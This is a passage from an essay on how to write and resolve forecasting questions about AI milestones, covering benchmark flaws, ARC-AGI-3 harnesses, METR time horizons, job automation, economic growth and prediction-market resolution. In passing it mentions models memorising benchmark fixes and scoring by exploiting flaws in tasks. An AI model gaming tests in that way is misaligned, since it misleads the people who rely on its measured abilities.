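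Forecasters' comments support this explanation, though not strongly. When someone opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement that the system be unified, not because he expected AI to stall. The reasons users attached to the Metaculus question are less helpful. In October 2025, the two with the most votes were a war over Taiwan, with 27, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, with 22, while delays in connecting data centers to the grid had no votes.

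Alternatively, many forecasters may have entered a date for AGI as they imagine it, without reading the criteria. But in that case, they should have moved both dates in the same direction.

Between July and late October, the easier median moved almost a year earlier and the harder one about two years, which a shortage of tests can't explain. Several strong models came out during that time, including GPT-6 Astra, which taught itself to play unfamiliar games in a test discussed below. Better models can bring the date forward even if nobody plans to run the four tests, because they make it more likely that a developer will vouch for its system or that experts will accept indirect evidence. Forecasters also put a quarter of their probability before September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of those forecasts were probably old. But the question resolves to the day when someone first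 described the successful system in public, so a forecaster may reasonably believe that the system already exists and that the vote will come later.

### Faulty problems and answer keys

A question about a single benchmark avoids most of this trouble, because somebody runs the test whenever a new model comes out. The result may still not mean what the asker thinks, sometimes because the test itself is flawed.

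SWE-bench Verified collects 500 real problems from open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

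Suppose a forecaster had asked, "Will an AI model score at least 90% on SWE-bench Verified before 2027?" A model that fixed every bug correctly could have scored as low as 84%, in which case the question would have resolved no. A weaker model could have resolved it yes by remembering the specific fixes the tests required, so the result might have depended more on memory than on programming skill.

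FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the collection's problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer separate the best models.

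The question "Will an AI system score at least 95% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before 2027?" would therefore have resolved yes on the corrected set. On the original set, 95% meant 48 of the 50 problems. If the answer key was wrong for three, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored 94%, and the question could never have resolved yes. A question that named only "FrontierMath Tier 4" would have left the resolver to choose a version.

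The harder Metaculus question has a similar weakness, because it requires 75% in every MMLU subject. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would fail.

### One model, two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small turn-based games without instructions. It has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed the level. When ARC Prize, a nonprofit, released the test in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as a possible early warning of AGI.

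"Will an AI model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027?" now has two defensible answers, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the game and the model. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long conversations.

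| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning usually helps a lot with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra scores 34 points higher with its own memory features and no extra reasoning than it does at maximum effort without those features.

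There is a good case for each harness. ARC Prize wants to compare models under equal conditions and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the minimal interface. It also wanted to keep human ingenuity out of the score. Before the launch, its researchers gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a hand-built harness, and it scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On the other side, *momom2's shortform* objects that a harness is the obvious next step for getting better at such problems. Astra's memory features also aren't tailored to particular games. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, and customers will use the model with those features switched on. A forecaster should specify the Standard harness to compare companies, or the developer's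 own set-up to learn what a buyer can do with the model.

Traders ran into this problem months before Astra. In April 2026 the creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* noticed that somebody had scored about 80% on the public games using Opus 4.6 with a simple harness. He feared that the market would become a race to submit a harness for verification, and he leaned toward counting only "relatively plain" language models. One trader replied that nobody could objectively define scaffolding (added software such as a harness). Another wanted to accept whatever ARC Prize put on its leaderboard. Astra passed 50% with both harnesses, so the choice between them makes no difference at that threshold, though it would have decided the market at 90%.

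Cost limits can also change the answer. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, and according to a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems below that amount are shown. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 and its cheapest run cost more than $17,000, but ARC Prize published the scores anyway. A resolver who applied the written policy strictly would have had to ignore them.

Questions about an earlier version of the test show that such limits matter. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved to December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. On Manifold, a trader argued that a similar market should resolve to "no" on the same evidence, because o3 had gone far over that market's cost limit.

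Even an undisputed score of 99.9% wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result.

### Time horizons beyond the test

METR's time horizon looks less likely to saturate because it has no maximum score. METR gives a model many tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with that time. The 50% time horizon is the time at which the curve falls to 50%. In early 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

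However, a curve needs data on both sides of the halfway point, and METR has few very long tasks. In May it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose METR's eight longest tasks each take 16 hours, and a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If the model completes six of the eight, its odds are 3 to 1, and its estimated horizon is 3 × 16 = 48 hours. If it completes seven, its odds are 7 to 1, and the estimate more than doubles to 112 hours. If it completes all eight, these tasks set no upper limit on the estimate.

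The question "Before June 2026, will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours?" would have resolved no, because METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview doesn't establish 24. But the model may well have had a horizon of 24 hours or more. The question would have resolved no mainly because METR lacked longer tasks to test it on.

With a deadline one month later, the answer would have depended on how METR scored the runs. In June METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours under one scoring rule, which would have resolved the question no, and more than 270 hours under another, which would have resolved it yes. METR didn't consider either figure robust. The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller one, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, as Anthropic and others estimate. A question about time horizons should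 therefore specify the scoring rule, including how to score a model that gets the right result by exploiting a flaw in the task.

Evaluators can also change the rules while a question is open. In April 2026 ARC Prize started comparing models with the median player on each level instead of the second-best, and it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The person who ran Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was annoyed because people had already traded under the old rules. He would have preferred to keep them, but he adopted the new ones because ARC Prize doesn't publish the detailed results from its private games, so nobody outside could calculate scores under the old rules. The change added only about half a percentage point, too little to matter much for a 50% threshold. METR's correction in March 2026 had a larger effect, lowering the time horizons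 of recent models by up to 20%, enough to take a model from 12 hours to below 10.

### Olympiad gold and the value of an outside judge

Some tests have organizers with no stake in AI. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, gives high school students six problems each year, each worth seven points. The problems are new, so a model can't have memorized the answers, and experienced graders decide how many points a flawed proof earns.

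In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal that year. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. The olympiad's graders marked Gemini's work, but former medalists marked the OpenAI model's proofs for the company. Either model would have missed gold if a stricter grader had taken off one point, so it matters who the graders work for. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions about AI, counts an olympiad gold by 2025 as the only one of its five settled forecasts to come true.

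The question "Will an AI system win gold at the 2025 olympiad?" resolves yes on DeepMind's result, whether or not OpenAI's counts. The same question about 2026 is harder to settle because developers claimed gold-level results without the organizers' confirmation. Those claims are enough if the criteria accept a credible statement from a developer, as Metaculus's AGI questions do, but not if the criteria require the organizers' confirmation, even if every proof is correct.

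Question writers have to decide what else counts as winning. Before the 2025 contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued that one could test a newer model on the most recent exam, provided it hadn't seen the problems. This would measure ability more fairly, since the result wouldn't depend on who enters in July. But it would also allow the question to be decided by evidence produced after the contest, without an official grader. Another Metaculus question asks when a publicly available language model will achieve gold. It excludes experimental systems that only their developers can use, and the median forecast from its 28 forecasters was July 2026.

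Olympiad problems have known solutions, and questions about research are harder to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news of AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong. When she checked for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

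### Why forecasters keep using benchmarks

Despite these faults, benchmarks give answers quickly and cheaply. ARC Prize published Astra's scores on the day the model was released, and its policy allows at most 30 days, while the trial of automated research described earlier would take 90. Running Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. Testing people was also cheap. ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 for each 90-minute session, and about 500 of them took part in setting the human standard.

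An evaluator can also repeat a benchmark under the same conditions to track progress over time. With a common interface, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, asks developers not to retain them, and compares scores on public and private games for signs that models have learned the test. It admits that some private games may still leak over time. It also reports a single run rather than an average, so luck affects every score.

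Outsiders can also audit a benchmark, whereas nobody could audit Jensen Huang's declaration of AGI in the same way. OpenAI found the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified by going through individual problems, and Epoch could correct FrontierMath and rerun models on it.

Most of the disputes above come from details that a question writer could have fixed in advance. For ARC-AGI-3, the question might read:

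> Before January 1, 2027, 00:00 UTC, will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 90% for any AI model on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3, using its Standard harness? A run of any cost counts. The scoring rules in force on the day of the run apply. If ARC Prize changes them in a way that moves existing scores by more than two percentage points, the question is canceled.

This wording can't keep the question useful for long. ARC Prize expects to release a new version of its test about once a year, partly because old games leak and partly because they become too easy for newer models. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest level rose from around 5% in July 2025 to saturation about 14 months later, in September 2026. A forecaster can ask a precise question about next year's score on an existing benchmark, but a question about 2030 would probably have to name a test that nobody has written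 yet.

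## Jobs, revenue and economic growth as milestones

A model can score 99% on a benchmark without changing how anyone works. Most claims that AI will transform the world are about people's work and income, so many forecasters prefer to ask about those directly. Questions about jobs will also still make sense in 2035, whereas few of today's benchmarks will. But jobs and growth depend on managers, regulators and customers as well as on AI.

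### Able to replace, or has replaced

The dialogue that included a question about a thousandfold rise in energy use also included one about when AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". In late 2023 Habryka and colleagues recorded medians of 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil, or roughly 2027, 2037 and the mid-2060s. Remote jobs are convenient for this question because people do them entirely through a computer, so slow progress in robotics can't delay the milestone. The word "current" excludes jobs invented later.

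The words "be able to" matter most. Cotra gave a probability of about 25% that AI systems would be able to take over 99% of these jobs within three or four years, whether or not companies had rolled them out. Erdil thought even perfect digital copies of productive people would take a few years, maybe as long as a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. The same forecaster could therefore give dates ten years apart for when AI is "able to replace" workers and when it "has replaced" them.

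Payroll records would eventually show that AI had replaced people, but not whether it could replace those still employed. To test that, a resolver would have to choose a sample of remote jobs, give an AI system the same accounts, colleagues and deadlines as a person, and watch it for months.

Researchers have tested single tasks instead. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, though only at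 a minimally sufficient quality. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* similarly proposes picking tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly testing how well AI does them.

Even a 97% success rate on tasks doesn't establish that AI could hold a job. If a project has 20 steps, any failure ruins it, and failures are independent, a system that succeeds at 97% of steps will complete 54% of projects. At 88%, it will complete only 8%. A failed step does less damage in real projects, because workers can notice and fix mistakes. But workers also have to find out which tasks need doing, and a test that supplies the tasks doesn't measure this.

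Asking whether AI has replaced people raises a different problem, because work changes as machines take it over. *AI safety forecasting questions* measures automation by how many fewer hours people would need in a later year to produce everything they produced in 2023, or close substitutes. By this kind of measure, it estimates that about 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has disappeared, since managers now write their own emails. Measuring this across the whole economy might take a small research project.

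Much of the work in that project would be deciding what counts as a close substitute. The list accepts ordering screens at McDonald's as a substitute for waiters, although a waiter is more attentive. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that a company might design a new kind of restaurant around what machines do well, without automating the old kind. Portable music players didn't automate concert halls either. If people in 2035 ask a chatbot for advice they would once have bought from a consultant, the resolver has to decide whether AI has automated consulting or people have stopped paying for it.

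### Why 99% and 99.999% are different questions

The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. If AI could do 99% of them, there would still be about 1.6 million it couldn't do. At 99.999%, there would be about 1,600. The National Football League alone has 1,696 players (32 teams of 53), so a question with the higher threshold couldn't resolve yes until machines could replace some professional football players, unless the criteria excluded jobs in which customers want to see a person. A forecaster who expects AI to be able to do nearly everyone's job by 2040 could still reasonably answer "never" to that question.

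The dates would be far apart even without such jobs. Suppose the odds that AI can do a randomly chosen job double every year. Going from 50% of jobs (odds of 1 to 1) to 99% (99 to 1) takes 6.6 years and covers about 78 million jobs. Going from 99% to 99.999% (99,999 to 1) takes another ten years and covers fewer than 1.6 million. The higher threshold mostly measures how long it takes AI to become able to do the work of a few unusual occupations.

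A percentage also needs a base year. *AI safety forecasting questions* says that more than 99% of labor is already automated in one sense, because most people no longer work on farms. The percentage needs a unit too, such as tasks or jobs. AI could do 99% of the tasks in every job without completely replacing anyone if the remaining 1% always required a person.

### The automated coder

Ability is easier to judge in a single occupation at a single company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that lets an AI company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

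The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now uses a somewhat weaker milestone called the "automated coder". AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so the resolver has to judge what the company would do. Employment figures wouldn't help much. Suppose a company's engineers could build 100 features a month without AI, its AI systems could build 120 without the engineers, and together they could build 400. The company has an automated coder, but it would keep its engineers because firing them would cut its output from 400 features a month to 120.

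The project first forecast the milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon a superhuman coder would need had run from one month to 1,200 years. In 2026 the project added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the project's simplest model, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every *d* months, the time to get from an uplift of *u* to an uplift of *U* is

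*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which gives 21 months. Each of the other rows below changes one of these estimates.

| Estimate | Time to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
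| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |

The threshold makes little difference, but much depends on the size of today's uplift, which people disagree about. The figure of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate the uplift. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought understated the effect because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to take part.

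Revenue is easier to check than uplift, though it is a less direct measure of coding. The project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. It extrapolated this relationship and guessed what revenue would accompany an automated coder. But a company can also increase its revenue by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizon, uplift and revenue. However, he guessed the inputs for all three, and the project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

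A question about revenue needs to specify how revenue is measured. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil pictured individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year in ten years' time. If one of them announced annualized revenue of $65 billion, the question "Will the company's revenue reach $30 billion a year?" could resolve either way. An annualized figure is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had done for several years, the annualized figure is 2.3 times what the company earned over the previous 12 months, so $65 billion would correspond to only about $28 billion.

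Revenue grew much faster than Erdil had expected. A commenter on the dialogue calculated that OpenAI's revenue, which was $4 billion in 2024, would reach about $30 billion in 2026 if it kept tripling every year. Erdil replied that revenue was a particularly important surprise, and he shortened his median for remote jobs from 40 years away to 30. He didn't shorten it further because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved at about the rate he expected.

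### Doubling the world economy

Economic growth reflects AI's combined effects across all occupations. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking whether world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four years must end before the single year begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would also count as a four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years.

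The question is about how suddenly growth accelerates, not when. If output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%, it rises 2.4-fold in the first four years. It has therefore already doubled before the one-year doubling, and the answer is yes. If it grows by 3%, 3%, 5% and 30% and then by 100%, it rises by only 45% before the one-year doubling, and the answer is no. The one-year doubling comes in the fifth year in both cases, but governments get more warning in the first. If output never doubles within four years, the question never resolves.

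A question with a lower growth threshold would resolve sooner. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, colleagues at Epoch AI, compared forecasts of when US growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away and Erdil's was 30 to 35. But growth can exceed 5% for reasons other than AI, as it did in 2021, when the US economy grew by about 6% because it was recovering from the pandemic. Erdil suggested requiring several consecutive years above 5%, which would rule out most recoveries.

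The greater danger may be that a question about economic growth misses a large advance in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. In its scenario of rapid progress, AI can complete years of research in days by 2030. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports that even in that scenario only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. If the other groups are right, a question about 5% growth by 2030 would resolve no even if AI had become that capable.

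Employment might not be a clear measure of AI progress either. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, economists expect US labor force participation to fall from 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, but their median overall forecast was already a fall of 1.6%. Whoever resolves the question would be looking for a difference of a percentage point or two in a figure that also falls when more people retire.

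Statisticians publish growth figures weeks or months after the period they cover and then revise them, sometimes for years. If the first estimate is 5.1% and the next is 4.9%, the answer to whether growth exceeded 5% depends on which estimate the question's criteria specify.

### All tasks and all occupations

Experts' forecasts about jobs can depend more on how the question is worded than on any evidence about AI. In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks some participants when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do each one better and more cheaply than human workers.

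The table gives the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each milestone. The dates for all tasks and both dates for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The other dates for all occupations come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
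|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption can't easily explain the gap, because participants in the 2023 survey were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

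The order of the questions may have contributed to the gap. The 2023 survey asked participants about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before asking them to give a date for all occupations. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may think full automation is further off than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. The researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, but they think the different definitions and framings contributed.

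Different people answered each version, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But a journalist could cite either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey as the date when AI will be able to do all human work. It is safer to compare answers to the same wording across years. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for all tasks moved five years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 18 years earlier, so both versions suggest that researchers came to expect faster progress. Even the latest answers are dated, though, because AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

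### Adoption surveys and companies' own figures

A survey can track how many businesses use AI as long as its question stays the same. The US Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so forecasters can't compare figures from before the change with those from after it.

A change in a survey's wording could resolve a milestone question even if no firm had changed what it does. Suppose a survey asks whether firms use AI to make their products, and 10% say yes. The next survey asks whether they use AI anywhere in the business, and 18% say yes. The question "When will AI adoption pass 15%?" would then resolve because of the new wording. The resolution criteria should include the exact survey question and cancel the forecast if its wording changes.

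AI companies publish figures that are closer to what many people asking about AI progress want to know, such as Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges. Such changes would take much longer to appear in national statistics. But the company decides what to count. Suppose a developer reported that AI led a quarter of its research projects. The question "Will the developer report a share of at least 50% by March 2027?" would be easy to resolve, but the answer could change because the developer redefined "led" or reclassified some projects. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by rating a random sample of projects under a fixed definition.

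Surveys of employees have a similar bias, since people who build AI may be unusually optimistic about it or unusually well informed. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% among US workers. But 95% of the staff expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year. These answers are compatible, because if AI takes over much of a company's existing work, the company may still hire people to do more of the rest.

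### When slow adoption is part of the question

Regulation can delay all these milestones without making AI less capable. Kokotajlo said in the dialogue that he had assumed governments and companies wouldn't slow AI down by more than a year. The AI Futures Project later realized it had been unclear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. It now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This lets its forecasters focus on the technology, but if a government slows AI down, nobody will be able to score their forecasts.

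Some forecasts, though, should include the delay between AI being able to do a job and workers losing it. A labor ministry planning retraining programs needs to know when people will lose their jobs, so its forecast must account for slow hiring, cautious customers and legal obstacles. If AI could replace accountants in 2028 but a licensing law protected them until 2035, a ministry that relied on a forecast of AI's abilities would act seven years early.

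An agency that worries about losing control of AI should ask forecasting questions about what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to use AI engineers long before the wider economy does, so the agency could see almost no change in national employment while AI systems were already doing most of a developer's research. Cotra is less sure that AI could do so much research with so little effect on the wider economy. In a later comment on the dialogue, she wrote that AI agents were doing useful work for programmers but remained useless to her. She had expected a product that could book flights and restaurants by then, and she counted its absence as some evidence that powerful AI was further away. Kokotajlo gave it little weight because he had expected useful assistants to become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence.

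## Who decides whether a milestone has been reached

Whoever settles a question about automated jobs has to decide when AI has replaced a worker. Careful wording narrows that decision but rarely removes it, and questions about AGI leave even more to the resolver's judgment. When OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally thought "we're there", people had already bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI at Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, the contract pays out if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces by December 31, 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI.

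A trader who bet on yes could argue that a company's president is an official representative, and one who bet on no could reply that a personal opinion isn't an announcement. The terms allow both readings, so the answer depends on who applies them and how freely that person may interpret them.

| Who settles it | What this protects | What forecasters end up predicting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
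| A resolver who reads the criteria strictly | Forecasters who relied on the text | Whether events will match the wording | The answer contradicts what everyone knows happened |
| A named arbiter | The asker's intent | What that person will think | The arbiter is biased, or disappears |
| A council of experts | Questions that need technical judgment | What the experts will believe | The experts know no more than the forecasters |
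| A survey of experts | Against one judge's bias | Opinion in the field | Wording and sampling decide the result |
| A vote of token holders | Against control by the website | How the voters will vote | Voters have money on the result |
| AI agents | Staff time | What the agents will find online | Copies of one model share its mistakes |

### A missile launch without a confirmation

The North Korean missile question, which resolved no because the Pentagon never confirmed the launch, was a contract on Tradesports, a betting exchange. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Tradesports made "numerous efforts" to get the confirmation, but the Pentagon said it would not make a statement because the details were a matter of national intelligence. Tradesports' spokesman, Matt Bonner, argued that the source of confirmation was an integral part of the contract, and that traders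 had a duty to know the rules before placing an order.

People who had correctly predicted the launch lost their money, but Bonner had a point. If Tradesports had waived the rule, anyone who had read it and bet on the Pentagon's silence would have lost instead. Strict reading also leaves less room for corruption. A resolver who is free to interpret the criteria could secretly bet on one side and then choose the interpretation that wins the bet. Juan Gil's 2021 *Types of specification problems in forecasting* didn't consider this a big problem as long as forecasters could move to a competing website, but much less money was at stake then. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that monthly trading on prediction markets grew from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026.

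Under strict reading, forecasters have to predict what the named source will publish as well as what will happen. *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from the cryptocurrency investment firm a16z crypto, describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. The rules relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't show the shutdown as over until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An AI benchmark question with a year-end deadline could go wrong in the same way if a model passed the threshold on December 30 but the evaluator didn't update its leaderboard until January.

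### The cultured-meat bet

Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris had several disputes over the wording of their 2016 bet on cultured meat. By late 2021 a company called SuperMeat had a test kitchen that served cultured meat, at first for free. It was unclear whether a test kitchen was a restaurant and whether giving food away could count as selling it. The deadline was also unclear, because "by the end of 2021" could mean that a restaurant had to be selling the meat regularly as the year ended, or that any earlier period of regular sales would do.

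The bet's wording could be read in several ways, so the arbiter had to add definitions that the bettors had left out. This arrangement still suited a private bet, because the two people who had asked the question were its only forecasters and nobody else had relied on a different reading.

Thousands of forecasters on a website may not agree on what a question is for, so they have to guess which purpose the arbiter has in mind. Gil points out that this problem arises only when the ruling is hard to predict. If the purpose is clear and forecasters trust the arbiter, they can ignore small defects in the wording and forecast the event itself. Few people who bet on a missile launch, for example, would have been surprised by a yes. So the main argument for strict reading, that forecasters can predict the ruling, sometimes supports ruling by the question's purpose.

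Forecasters have argued about how far to take this. For example, a resolver could settle in minutes whether Democrats will pass H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate. The US bill restricts "straw purchases" of firearms (buying a gun for somebody else). But the answer would be no if Congress put the same restrictions into another bill, or passed a moderate Republican's adapted version instead. It could be yes even if the president then vetoed the bill. Asking whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280" is closer to what the asker wants to know, but could lead to a dispute if Congress enacts a much weaker law.

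One proposed compromise is to use intent to interpret ambiguous wording, but to follow clear wording even when the result is absurd. Under this rule the missile contract still resolves no, while the arbiter of the meat bet asks what the bettors wanted to find out. However, people disagree about which wording is clear. An author may find a question unambiguous and still get complaints from confused forecasters, and this becomes more likely as more people take part.

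The compromise still seems sound, provided that the question writer states the purpose before anyone forecasts. The writer can easily add a sentence such as "This question is meant to track what AI systems can do, not what companies claim," which gives the resolver a basis for the ruling and lets forecasters anticipate it.

### Markets on announcing AGI

Polymarket's AGI contract has no such sentence, and earlier versions didn't need one. PolyCoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* records $907,000 of trading on the 2024 contract, which resolved "no". The 2025 contract used the same terms, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows "yes" trading at a tenth of a cent on the dollar near the end. OpenAI had said nothing close enough to an announcement to worry traders.

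Other markets word the event differently, which matters when an executive says something like "we're there". Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which resolved no on August 8, 2025, would have accepted press releases, blog posts or "statements from key executives" at the model's release. Under the same terms for GPT-6 Astra, there would have been a strong case for counting Brockman's remark. But Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* requires an "official public announcement", which a personal opinion probably isn't.

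All these markets are about what a company will claim, although their titles don't always make this clear. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a contract with a 44% chance for "before 2030". The contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and the rules name OpenAI as the source. A reader who saw only the title would take 44% as a forecast about technology. The chance of an announcement could be higher or lower than the chance of AGI itself, because OpenAI might announce AGI early to impress investors or keep quiet for legal reasons.

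The best-documented objections concern a Manifold market, *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, which was meant to count more than official statements. It used OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the time, OpenAI's licenses to Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. The market's creator reasoned that OpenAI might make its claim privately, so withholding a model from Microsoft on the grounds that it was AGI would count as a "hint". The creator promised to judge hints subjectively and not to trade in the market.

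One trader sold his whole position because he thought withholding a piece of technology proved nothing about AGI. The market's creator explained that withholding it would count only if it was done because of AGI, and the trader bought back in. Later, a news article suggested that some OpenAI executives might declare AGI to get out of the Microsoft contract. Another trader objected that the market could now resolve yes even if everyone agreed OpenAI hadn't achieved AGI.

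By then the creator had deleted their account. The trader had been fairly confident that the creator cared about actual AGI and would have ruled accordingly, but had no idea how literally a replacement would read the criteria. The market had started as a forecast of OpenAI's behavior and had partly become a forecast of how an unknown moderator would read someone else's rules. The trader asked how to reach the arbiters of abandoned markets and suggested that Manifold auction those markets off. In November 2024 the market stood at 30%. By July 2025 it had about 1,800 traders and stood at 19%, and its title on Manifold's page included an instruction to read the description of "hint at".

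A company's employees also know more than other traders about what it will announce. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Such bets would make prices more accurate, but only as predictions of the company's publicity plans.

### When token holders vote

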